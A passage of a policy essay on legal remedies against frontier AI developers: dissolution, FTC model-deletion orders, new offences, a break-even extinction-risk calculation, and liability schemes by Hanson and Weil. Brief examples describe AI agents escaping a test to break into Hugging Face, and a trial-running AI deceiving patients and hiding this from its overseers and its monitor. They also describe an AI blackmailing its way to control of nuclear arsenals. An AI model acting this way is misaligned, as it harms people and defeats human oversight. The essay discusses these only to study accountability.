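Condemnation seems to require a penalty that hurts. PG&E's fine for 84 deaths equaled about two hours of its sales, which is hard to take seriously as condemnation. But a penalty can be far larger than that and still fall well short of closure. The need for condemnation therefore supports a conviction and a painful fine, and it supports closure only where no smaller penalty would be a credible response to what the company did.

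### What triggers these powers now

American courts and agencies can already close companies, or take away things they may need to survive, over harms far less severe than extinction.

| Measure | Conduct that triggers it | What the company loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine under section 8C1.1 of the sentencing guidelines | A crime by an organisation run primarily for a criminal purpose or by criminal means | All its net assets, up to the legal maximum |
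| Dissolution in New York | Fraud in setting up the company, exceeding its legal authority, persistently fraudulent or illegal business, or abuse of its powers against public policy | Its existence |
| Cancellation in Delaware | Abuse or misuse of the company's powers | Its existence |
| Exclusion from federal health programmes | Conviction for crimes against those programmes, abuse of patients, or felonies involving health-care fraud or controlled drugs | Payments from Medicare and Medicaid, for at least five years |
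| Debarment from federal contracts | Fraud, bribery and similar dishonesty, or serious failure to perform a contract | New federal contracts, usually for up to three years |
| FTC deletion order | Gathering data unlawfully or, in at least one case, using a system harmfully | The data and the models built with it |

None of these triggers depends on the number of victims. Section 8C1.1 applies to organisations run primarily for a criminal purpose or by criminal means, such as a front for fraud or drug dealing, or a hazardous-waste business with no lawful way to dispose of the waste. The judge sets the fine high enough to take all the assets left after innocent creditors are paid. The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability* describes the premise as fining a totally corrupt corporation "out of existence". The legal maximum can keep the fine below that level, since it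 is generally $500,000 for a felony or twice the gain or loss, whichever is greater.

Judges try to avoid closing ordinary companies. If a company cannot pay the minimum fine without endangering its survival, the guidelines, as reproduced by Justia, let the judge reduce it. A frontier developer with millions of lawful customers would almost certainly count as an ordinary company. Section 8C1.1 therefore shows that American law allows closure for finite harm, but it does not provide a way to close OpenAI or Google DeepMind after an accident.

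State dissolution powers have broader wording. New York State Senate's *Attorney-general's action for judicial dissolution* covers companies that do business in a "persistently fraudulent or illegal manner". But judges read such powers narrowly. In 2020 New York's attorney general sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, under a separate law for non-profits. She alleged that its leaders had spent millions of dollars of the group's money on themselves, including on private flights for the chief executive's family. The judge threw out the dissolution claims in 2022. According to the ruling in FindLaw's *People of the State of New York v. National Rifle Association*, dissolution "should be the last option, not the first". The alleged harm fell mainly on the NRA and its members and donors. The attorney general had not alleged that the misconduct benefited the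 NRA, that the group existed mainly to carry it out, or that it could no longer do its legitimate work.

A reckless AI developer would look worse than the NRA in one respect, because its misconduct would probably benefit the company and harm outsiders. But it would still have a large legitimate business, which could be enough to save it. Delaware did close Backpage, but the company had already pleaded guilty and stopped operating when a court approved the cancellation of four linked companies, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Backpage.com to Lose Delaware LLC Formations* (2019). The cancellation was not to take effect until a month after the federal criminal case ended. Justia's *Maryland Corporations and Associations Section 3-513* shows that the legislature prepared for milder cases by giving judges options short of forfeiture.

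Exclusion and debarment come closest to pure incapacitation. Debarment is officially meant to protect the government from dishonest suppliers, and the rules forbid using it as punishment. Exclusion from Medicare can put a hospital chain out of business, but an AI developer with mostly private customers could survive losing its federal business.

### Deleting the model

The FTC's deletion orders are the existing measure best suited to AI. In 2019, the FTC acted against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had deceptively collected Facebook users' data. The company had to delete the data and "any algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from it, as the law firm Locke Lord (2024) recounts.

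The next case was Everalbum, a photo app whose owner had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without proper consent. The settlement gave the company ninety days to destroy the affected models, and it reported in January 2022 that it had done so, according to Mintz (2024), another law firm. Before these cases, the FTC had let some violators keep algorithms built on improperly obtained data. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, said in a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum that Everalbum would have to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". A fine may be less than the model is worth, so the company could still profit. Deleting the model removes that gain, which is what people who object to putting a price on wrongdoing want.

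In 2022 the FTC used the same remedy against the owners of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, along with a $1.5 million penalty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) warned that deletion might become standard even where algorithms were not the real issue. The FTC later applied the remedy to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* distinguishes orders like this one, based on harmful use, from those based on unlawful data. The distinction matters for frontier developers because a model trained entirely on lawful data can still cause deaths.

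The data-based wording could impose a penalty far out of proportion to the violation if applied literally to a frontier model. Even if only one part in a million of the training data was unlawful, the model would still have originated "in part" from it, and a company might have to destroy a billion-dollar system over data worth a few thousand dollars. That could amount to closure for a developer with only one major model. When the model itself is dangerous, a use-based order has a clear advantage over dissolution because it destroys the weights that a receiver might otherwise sell.

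The FTC has become less willing to order deletion. In spring 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that people view deletion as one of "the more extreme measures", though he kept all options open (Law360, *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*). The agency has also set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing company. Hogan Lovells takes this as a sign that the FTC will require evidence of consumer harm before calling an AI product unfair (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*).

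### Making preventable AI harm a crime

Many of these powers require a crime, and an AI system cannot commit one. American law makes a company guilty of crimes that its employees commit as part of their jobs and for the company's benefit. An AI agent is not an employee and has no guilty mind. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers and ten patients die, the developer may have committed no crime, although a person who did the same would probably go to prison.

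Slabe proposes a new offence to close this gap. The prosecution would have to prove two elements:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute. Nobody would need to show that the system knew or intended anything.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment includes using it inside the company as well as releasing it to the public.

The company would then escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Slabe puts this burden on the company because the company holds the evidence about its safeguards.

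The model is a British offence, failure to prevent fraud, in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. If someone associated with a large organisation commits fraud intending to benefit it, the organisation is guilty unless it shows that it probably had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe also traces the idea to two American cases, *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975), in which the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of senior officers for violations they had not personally carried out. Officers who were powerless to prevent a violation had a defence.

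Slabe accepts strict liability for damages and for regulatory breaches such as missing a reporting deadline, but rejects it for this crime. The Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. Convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would also weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to carry. And it would discourage useful work, since AI has far more beneficial uses than an activity such as transporting nuclear waste.

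The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would extend the existing rules instead. *Employed Algorithms* proposes treating an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. The company would then answer for the algorithm's conduct as it does for a human employee's. To supply the missing mental state, *The Extended Corporate Mind* borrows the philosophical theory that a person's mind can include a notebook or calculator, and argues that a company's mind can include its algorithms.

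In the hospital case, a prosecutor using Diamantis's approach would have to show that the agent's behaviour fits an existing crime, such as unauthorised access to a computer, and prove a guilty state of mind. Slabe objects that Diamantis would infer that state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct that may be hard to prove. Under Slabe's offence, the prosecutor would have to prove the deaths and their connection to the developer's system, and the outcome would then depend on the developer's safeguards. Those safeguards would not affect guilt under Diamantis's approach, because an American company is responsible for its employees' crimes however well it supervised them.

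Diamantis's approach has the advantage of covering fraud, theft and every other corporate crime. Slabe's offence would miss anything below its harm threshold, possibly including the contained break-ins that prompted it. It also has the same gap as negligence law, because a developer that took every reasonable precaution would have a complete defence even if its product was too dangerous to exist.

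Neither proposal would close a company by itself. Slabe mentions orders to withdraw a model or withhold a capability, and probation with a supervised compliance programme. He expects few convictions, and hopes the threat of them will change how the industry works. But if the new offence were a felony, three convictions in ten years would be enough to start a case under the model charter act.

### Stopping the activity and keeping the company

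Opponents of closure say that courts can get the same protection, with less harm to customers and staff, by stopping the dangerous activity, replacing the managers or placing the company under supervision. Federal judges mostly use such measures. They put 84 of the 110 organisations sentenced in fiscal 2025 on probation, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. The commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2024) also lets a judge order measures to prevent future harm, such as a product recall, and require a trust fund to cover that harm if its size can reasonably be estimated.

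Diamantis, who wants companies to answer for more of what their algorithms do, is on this side of the argument. In *Corporate Incapacitation*, a reply to Thomas, he calls incapacitation socially destructive and would use it only to support other aims of punishment, such as rehabilitation. He told Corporate Crime Reporter that corporate fines don't work and that he would abolish them.

The NRA case shows how the milder approach can work. After the dissolution claims failed, a jury ordered the former chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, to repay almost $4.4 million and the former finance chief to repay $2 million. ABC News reported that an expert witness for the state called the group's policy manual "a dumpster fire" and warned that the group could return to its old ways without an independent monitor. The judge later barred LaPierre from paid work at the NRA for ten years but declined to appoint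 a monitor. Removing a few people made sense because they had allegedly enriched themselves at the organisation's expense.

Replacing managers makes less sense when the misconduct is how the company earns its money. A waste business with no lawful way to dispose of waste has no lawful business for new managers to run. Replacing managers also achieves little if a founder controls most of the votes and can choose successors who think the same way.

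Supervision works only if the supervisor can recognise danger. The monitor at Knoa Pharma looks for painkillers reaching the black market, but a monitor at a frontier developer would have to judge whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well after release. Many of the people best able to judge that work for the developers. An order to stop an activity is easier to check when the activity is visible, such as selling access to a model, than when it is research inside the company.

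All these alternatives also assume the company will obey. A judge can fine a company that breaks an order and jail officers who are personally responsible, but a very rich company may pay the fines and replace the officers. Someone who prefers supervision therefore has a reason to keep dissolution available for companies that defy it.

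## The argument that only extinction-level risk justifies closing a company

A company that defies a court can usually still pay for part of the harm it has done, and its victims are still there to collect the money. Neither would be true if its AI system had killed everyone. This difference suggests an argument for using damages against finite harm and keeping closure for extinction-level risk:

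1. A court can put a price on finite harm and make the company pay it.
2. After human extinction, nobody could compensate the victims, punish the company or learn from its mistake.
3. The law can therefore protect people from extinction only by acting beforehand.
4. No company is valuable enough to justify a real chance of extinction.
5. A government should therefore close a company whose work carries such a chance, and should make every other company pay for the harm it does.

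Several writers defend one or two of these steps. None concludes that only a risk of extinction justifies closing a company, and some of their reasoning counts against that conclusion.

### Where the steps come from

The idea that courts can put a price on finite harm comes from the economics of liability. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* illustrates it with a steam-train example.

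Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that nobody could sue over extinction, or over a lesser catastrophe that destroyed the legal system. Extinction would also leave nobody to correct the mistake. After an air crash, by contrast, investigators look for the fault and airlines fix it in the rest of the fleet. Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, doubts that this will be possible with AI. He expects in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that the most basic disputes about AI safety will remain open until it is too late to change course.

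In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) concludes that governments cannot wait for harm before they intervene. He wants companies to give evidence of safety before they train the most powerful systems.

Threatening a company in advance with a huge penalty would not be enough, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview, the host describes the worry that a company would take a risk that is much worse for the world than for itself. Extinction would kill its managers too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but they would keep much of the profit if all went well, while the other eight billion people share the danger.

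Some people stay involved with AI companies even though they believe in the danger. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told a lecture audience in November 2026 that the chance of AI leaving them dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally within a year was "maybe 20 percent". Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, asks why anyone who thinks so would stay. One possible answer is that a board member is well placed to reduce the risk.

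The essay *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* comes closest to claiming that no company is worth a real chance of extinction. It starts from the ordinary rule that people should pay for the damage they do and insure themselves against damage they could not afford. Ordinary insurance against extinction would be cheap and useless, since the insurer would never have to pay out. The essay therefore proposes that a developer pay everyone it endangers in advance for permission to take the risk. A developer that could not afford this would have to shut down. The author doubts that any institution could run such a scheme, and instead asks governments to enforce a worldwide shutdown of AI development.

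### The break-even risk

American regulators often value a life at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, the lives of all 8.2 billion people are worth $82 quadrillion. By comparison, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026.

Suppose that closing the company would destroy all of that value and would remove a probability p of human extinction. Closing it does more good than harm if

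p × $8.2 × 10^16 > $1.75 × 10^12,

which means a p of more than about 1 in 47,000. The *Apocalypse insurance* scheme gives the same answer from another direction. If Anthropic handed out its whole market value to everyone alive, each person would get about $213, which at $10 million a life pays for a 1 in 47,000 chance of death. A developer that imposed a 10% chance of death would owe each person $1 million.

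A hundred deaths come to $1 billion, under 0.1% of the company's value. Closing Anthropic over them would destroy 1,750 times as much as the deaths cost. For larger disasters, the result depends on how likely they are:

| Possible disaster | Loss at $10 million a life | Chance at which closing the company breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 deaths | $1 billion | None, since even certain deaths would cost less than the company is worth |
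| 175,000 deaths | $1.75 trillion | Certainty |
| 1 million deaths | $10 trillion | About 1 in 6 |
| 820 million deaths, a tenth of humanity | $8.2 quadrillion | About 1 in 4,700 |
| Everyone dies | $82 quadrillion | About 1 in 47,000 |

### A line well short of extinction

In this calculation, closing a company is justified once the expected harm exceeds what the company is worth, and nothing changes abruptly at extinction. For Anthropic, that threshold is 175,000 expected deaths, about 0.002% of humanity. A 1% chance of 17.5 million deaths would be enough.

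Pricing also fails at about the same point, because a company worth $1.75 trillion cannot pay $10 trillion for a million deaths. According to Noema's article, a million deaths would bankrupt the developer. Weil, in the AXRP interview, calls such harms "practically non-compensable", a category that includes extinction but also much smaller harms. *Apocalypse insurance* sets a similar threshold, because it treats imposing any risk one cannot pay for as a kind of theft.

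A defender of the extinction threshold could reply that people can learn from a disaster only if some of them survive it. If an AI-designed pathogen killed a million people, governments would pass new laws that made a second such pandemic less likely, but nobody would be left to do this after extinction. This is a good reason to count extinction as worse than the number of deaths alone suggests, but it does not help the first million victims or enable the company to pay for their deaths. The argument is therefore stronger with "uninsurable harm" in place of "extinction-level risk". A company could then be closed over a disaster that humanity would survive, but would still only have to pay for one that killed a hundred people.

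The number of deaths that would justify closing a company depends on what the company is worth. A start-up worth $100 million would reach that threshold at ten deaths, even if its product were no more dangerous than one sold by Anthropic. This is a reason to treat the 175,000 figure as an illustration of the reasoning rather than a number to write into a statute.

### What the calculation leaves out

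A company's market value reflects what investors expect to earn from it and leaves out the benefits to customers and everyone else. If the full value to society were ten times the market value, the break-even risk would rise to 1 in 4,700. At a hundred times, it would be 1 in 470.

Market value can also overstate the loss from closure, since many customers could switch to a rival. The share price does not reflect the extinction risk, because an investor would gain nothing by selling to avoid it. If everyone died, the money would be as useless as the share.

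The calculation also leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for closure. If extinction would prevent another trillion people from existing, and their lives counted as much as those of people alive now, the break-even risk would fall to about 1 in 5.8 million. Philosophers disagree about whether failing to bring people into existence is a loss at all. The case for closure does not depend on the answer if the risk to people already alive is anywhere near the percentages that experts give.

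### If rivals carry on

The calculation assumes that closing the company removes the whole risk, but competitors might build the same system a few months later, in the same country or in China. A Treasury official raised the concern about China in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Yudkowsky is far more worried about AI than the Treasury is, but he agrees in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that shutting down any single company would not change the overall course.

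Closing one company can be worthwhile even if it removes only a small part of the total risk. Let p be the total risk and s the share of it that disappears with the company. Closure breaks even when s × p is about 1 in 47,000. If the total risk is 10%, s has to be only 1 in 4,700, or about 0.02%. If the total risk is 1%, s has to be about 0.2%. A leading developer's share could easily be larger than that, simply because its closure would slow the race a little.

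But closing a company would raise the total risk if it were the most careful developer and its customers and engineers moved to a careless one. A commenter on the essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* imagines an unscrupulous rival telling investors, the day after the closure, that AI has become so powerful that a competitor has closed itself, and that his own firm has a new technique for keeping it safe. If closure raises the risk of extinction, the enormous value of human survival counts against it. An increase in that risk of 1 in 47,000 would do as much damage as the loss of all of Anthropic's value. A government that closes a developer therefore needs reason to think that the remaining ones will not be worse.

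The essay's author answers that a closure would change what other companies do. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be telling the world that its own product might kill everyone, and governments and competitors would find that hard to ignore. The author still thinks one shutdown would probably not bring good regulation by itself. This answer also applies mainly to a company that closes voluntarily. When a court forces a company to close, the public learns what officials think of the danger, but the company's own experts may be insisting that their work is safe.

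A rule that binds every developer would deal with the problem more directly. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide treaty restricting the specialised hardware that companies use to train and run frontier models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that even selfish states might agree to such a treaty. In its model, each state weighs the benefits of racing against the cost of humanity losing control of AI. If that cost is high enough relative to the other factors, a moratorium serves the state's own interest, because winning the race is likely to destroy the winner.

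The states' choices depend on how bad they believe a loss of control would be. As signs of growing concern, the paper cites the Bletchley Declaration on catastrophic AI risks, which 28 countries signed in 2023, and the network of AI safety institutes that eleven countries and the European Union agreed to form the next year. Both steps demand far less of governments than giving up frontier AI would, so they are weak evidence that any state would accept a moratorium.

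The objection about rivals is strongest when a court acts against one developer. It is much weaker when a legislature stops everyone in its country from doing the same dangerous work, and it disappears only if other countries stop that work too.

### Disputed probabilities

Most published estimates of extinction risk are far above 1 in 47,000, but they vary widely and do not all answer the same question. The newest large set of forecasts is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). It asked about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which most people could survive.

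*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes an earlier tournament that asked about extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and disease. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results of the best-known survey of AI researchers, which is from 2023. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question. Individual scientists have also given their own estimates. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calling his "ridiculously high".

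| Who made the estimate | What they estimated | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Experts on global risks, 2022 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Median 6% |
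| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Median 1% |
| Nanda, of Google DeepMind | AI causes extinction | At least 10% |
| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | Same question as the 2023 researchers | About 10% |

The language models' answer adds little, because they learned from text that already included people's published estimates. Who chooses to answer also makes a large difference. Organisers of a public event on the subject at Harvard asked the audience much the same question as the 2023 survey. The median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median. The audience had chosen to come, but AI had also advanced a good deal since the survey.

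Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support these percentages and that using a number makes a wild claim sound scientific. Her example is the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Senator Josh Hawley soon cited the same estimate, from three Anthropic researchers, in a letter announcing an investigation of OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*.

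Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the wording of the researchers' survey, arguing that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey that instead used an open question, asking more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Extinction was not the main worry for most of them. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about a harm that is happening now.

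The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the 2022 participants' forecasts on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so their record gives little reason to prefer the experts' estimate of 6% to the superforecasters' 1%.

Much of this dispute doesn't affect the result of the break-even calculation. Even a 1% risk is about 470 times the threshold. If the superforecasters are right about the risk from all causes, and AI accounts for only a hundredth of it, the AI risk is 1 in 10,000. That is still nearly five times the break-even level, although a single company would have to account for more than a fifth of it to justify closure. The experts' most cautious forecast also supports closure, without relying on extinction. A 2% chance of losing a tenth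 of humanity is an expected loss of $164 trillion, or 94 times Anthropic's market value, so a company responsible for just over 1% of that danger would meet the threshold for closure.

Shendruk's objection is harder to answer this way, because it applies to low risk estimates as much as to high ones. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show whether it exceeds 1 in 47,000. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof. A court will never close a developer on such evidence if the state must prove danger, but it might close every developer if they must prove safety.

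### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind this argument. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet, which could transform society and still remain a tool under human control. They think humans can keep that control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they consider superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, incoherent.

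The main evidence offered is that organisations adopt new technology slowly when mistakes have serious consequences. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric power because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and their work. The program AlphaZero took only a few hours of playing against itself to become better than any human at games such as chess, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of development because developers could not let them learn by crashing. Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it had used in testing was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, which gives people time to find faults before a system controls anything important.

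Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic interventions would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They expect such a technology to cause harms similar to those of earlier ones, including inequality, which closing developers could worsen by concentrating control of AI. The break-even calculation omits such harms because it includes only the company's value. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient to failures.

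This is a serious case against closing companies now, but it doesn't show that the risk is below the threshold. The essay presents a view of the median outcome and states that it does not try to quantify probabilities. A person can expect AI to be normal and still give disaster a 5% chance, just as a homeowner who expects no fire this year still buys insurance.

The essay also assumes that deploying AI creates much more risk than developing it. Yet the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test inside OpenAI. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, but slow adoption of AI by hospitals and factories could not have prevented it.

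### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If a loss is large enough, almost any probability of it outweighs an ordinary benefit. For a laboratory worth $10 million, the break-even risk of extinction is 1 in 8.2 billion. Nobody can tell a risk that small from zero, so an official who applied this calculation literally could close any biology start-up. Counting future generations makes the problem worse. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. However little the man believes the promise, the stranger can make the reward large enough to outweigh his doubts.

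Numbers this small can also support keeping the start-up open. There may be a 1 in 8.2 billion chance that it would have developed a vaccine that saves humanity from a future plague. Nobody can say which of the two probabilities is larger, so the formula gives no guidance.

Supporters of closure can reply that the estimates for AI are not tiny. A 5% risk of death is the risk in one round of Russian roulette with a twenty-chamber revolver, and people can reasonably refuse to play without relying on a philosophical trick. *Apocalypse insurance* accepts the small risk that an aeroplane will crash into someone's house, and proposes only a very small charge for it.

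This reply works if "a real chance" of extinction means more than "a chance above zero". A law could require a minimum probability, such as 1 in 1,000, and a specific account of how the company's work might lead to disaster. This would protect the start-up and the chemistry department. But that minimum would be about 47 times the break-even risk for Anthropic, and it would make the disagreement between experts matter more. For example, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 is above the break-even risk but below the minimum.

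### Stopping the work or ending the firm

Even if every step about extinction is right, the argument shows only that someone has to stop the dangerous work in time. A government could order a developer to stop training larger models and let it keep selling the ones it has. Commenters on *A frontier AI company should shut down* suggest this, and one adds that the company could put its effort into making existing models more reliable. If the order preserved half of Anthropic's value, it would cost society half as much as closure and would be worthwhile at half the risk, about 1 in 94,000. For Google, the difference would be greater, since dissolving the company to stop its AI research would also close its search engine.

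People who fear extinction mostly ask for measures of this kind. Miotti proposes a worldwide limit of 10^24 operations for training a model, which he describes as roughly the size of ChatGPT. Only one international institution could exceed it. He argues that most useful AI research, such as cancer detection, does not depend on ever-larger models and could continue.

Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, describes a lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 that seeks to halt advanced AI development at all five companies. He thinks the suit offers credible evidence that AI systems have got around safety controls, but that its claims about threats to humanity's existence are speculative. By contrast, the law professor Zephyr Teachout told Marcus (2026), in *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?*,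 that she favours dissolving corporations for repeatedly breaking the law.

Dissolving a company could even increase the risk, for example if a receiver sold the weights. One commenter on the shutdown essay expects that the American government would demand the weights, chips and research on national security grounds. The dangerous work would then continue under a different owner.

A company whose only business is the dangerous research may not survive an order to stop, so for that company the order differs little in practice from closure. Dissolution also remains useful against a company that defies the order, but a court could not wait for several violations, as it can with ordinary offences. A single violation might be enough to cause extinction, so the state must be able to physically stop the work at short notice.

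Miotti would have regulators run regular drills to time how long it takes them to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. Dissolving a company through the courts would take months at best, which is too slow for an emergency.

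## Making companies pay for catastrophic risk after smaller accidents

Some writers propose an alternative to both modest damages and closure. When an AI system injures a few people in a way that could easily have killed millions, they would make the developer pay for the injuries and also for the larger danger. The company would pay before a catastrophe, while it still had money and the courts still worked.

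The economist Robin Hanson proposed an early version in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario where an AI system is given the task of improving itself and suddenly becomes far more capable. Its goals change in the process, its owners notice nothing alarming, and it ends up killing everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than some people, but he wanted a policy that would help a great deal if the danger is real and do little harm if it isn't.

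He reasons that for every disaster this specific there should be many near misses. A system might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners' control but be unable to do much damage. If owners have to pay for near misses, and pay more for closer ones, the precautions they take should also make the full disaster less likely.

Hanson's formula for the damages is D = (M + H) × F^N. H is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers choose M (above zero) and F (above one). N is the number of conditions, out of eight, that contributed to the harm:

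- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property from someone other than its owner

Suppose lawmakers set M at $1 million and F at 2, and an accident does $9 million of harm. The owner owes $10 million if none of the conditions applies, $160 million if four do, and $2.56 billion if all eight do.

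Hanson's definition of a near miss still requires that someone be injured. A reply to Hanson, also titled *Foom Liability*, imagines an AI system that hacks and blackmails its way into apparent control of several nuclear arsenals before people shut it down, with no clear harm to anyone innocent. The reply would set the penalty at $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten, but under Hanson's definition the owner might owe nothing.

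Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide treaty, said he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it everywhere. But the formula is crude. Most of today's AI agents already meet two of the conditions, acting as agents and doing many kinds of task. With F at 2, their owners would pay four times the normal damages for accidents unrelated to catastrophe. Weil complained on AXRP that the conditions all count equally and that some are matters of degree, since a system can be partly self-improving.

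### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil proposes combining strict liability, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages for catastrophic risk, with juries estimating that risk. The punitive damages are the new part. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* describes them as a way to "pull forward" liability that no court could enforce after a catastrophe.

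In its simplest form, the calculation is:

punitive damages per case = expected uninsurable harm ÷ number of near-miss cases expected to succeed in court

If releasing a model creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $50 trillion, the expected harm is $500 million. If ten near-miss cases are likely to succeed, each should carry $50 million in punitive damages on top of the victims' compensation. The developer then expects to pay $500 million for the danger, so a safeguard that halves the danger is worth up to $250 million to it. Waiting six months for better safety tools may also save it money. The developer weighs these options itself, so the government doesn't need to know which safeguard is best.

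Weil's damages are for harm that never happened, whereas Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier makes a company pay for harm it caused but victims could not trace to it.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. It hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that is monitoring it. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages. (Both Hanson and Weil have suggested that some of this money should go to someone other than the victims.)

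The $2 billion total is correct only if a lawsuit like this was almost certain from the start. If there was only a one-in-four chance that the system would fail in such a visible way, the developer could have expected to pay only $500 million for $2 billion of danger. The total would have to be $8 billion to make up the difference. The formula must therefore use the number of cases expected when the developer released the system, which can be less than one.

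The scheme also needs a line between insurable and uninsurable harm. Weil told AXRP that liability policies currently stop at about $10 billion, though his article assumes a limit of $1 trillion. He would start with a low figure and raise it for any company that proved it could buy more cover. At $10 million a life, $10 billion pays for 1,000 deaths, so a company whose accident killed a hundred people would normally owe only compensation. It would also owe punitive damages if the way the system failed showed that it could have killed far more.

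Damages for a near miss can be large enough to end a company. If lives are valued the same way, a 1 in a million chance of human extinction costs $82 billion. At 1 in 47,000, the break-even risk for closing Anthropic, the cost equals the company's market value, and any higher risk would bankrupt a developer that had to pay in full. Weil accepts that if a single system had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the award would be too large to collect. So his scheme is an alternative to closure only when the risk from each system is small.

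### Which accidents should cost the most

Some small accidents have little to do with catastrophe. If the clinical-trial system merely miscalculated doses, better arithmetic would protect the patients without making a dangerous deception any less likely. Weil therefore adjusts each award for how far precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large one. He gives the full formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. With simpler letters, it is

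S = U × (C ÷ T) × (E ÷ A).

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff, and U is the expected uninsurable harm. C is that plaintiff's compensation, and T is the total compensation expected across all cases. E measures the link between the plaintiff's injury and the catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. A is the average of E across all the injuries.

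Take the $500 million danger again, with ten equally costly accidents expected, five of each kind:

| Accident | E | Punitive damages per case | Total for five cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The system deceives patients | 1 | $83.3 million | $416.7 million |
| The system miscalculates doses | 0.2 | $16.7 million | $83.3 million |

The total is still $500 million, but most of it now falls on the accidents that resemble a catastrophe.

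A developer can't reduce the total punitive damages it pays just by having fewer small accidents, unless it prevents all of them and so pays none. If it prevents half of each kind and leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, the punitive awards in the remaining cases double. Making the catastrophe less likely reduces the total even if the small accidents continue.

### Treating advanced AI like dynamite

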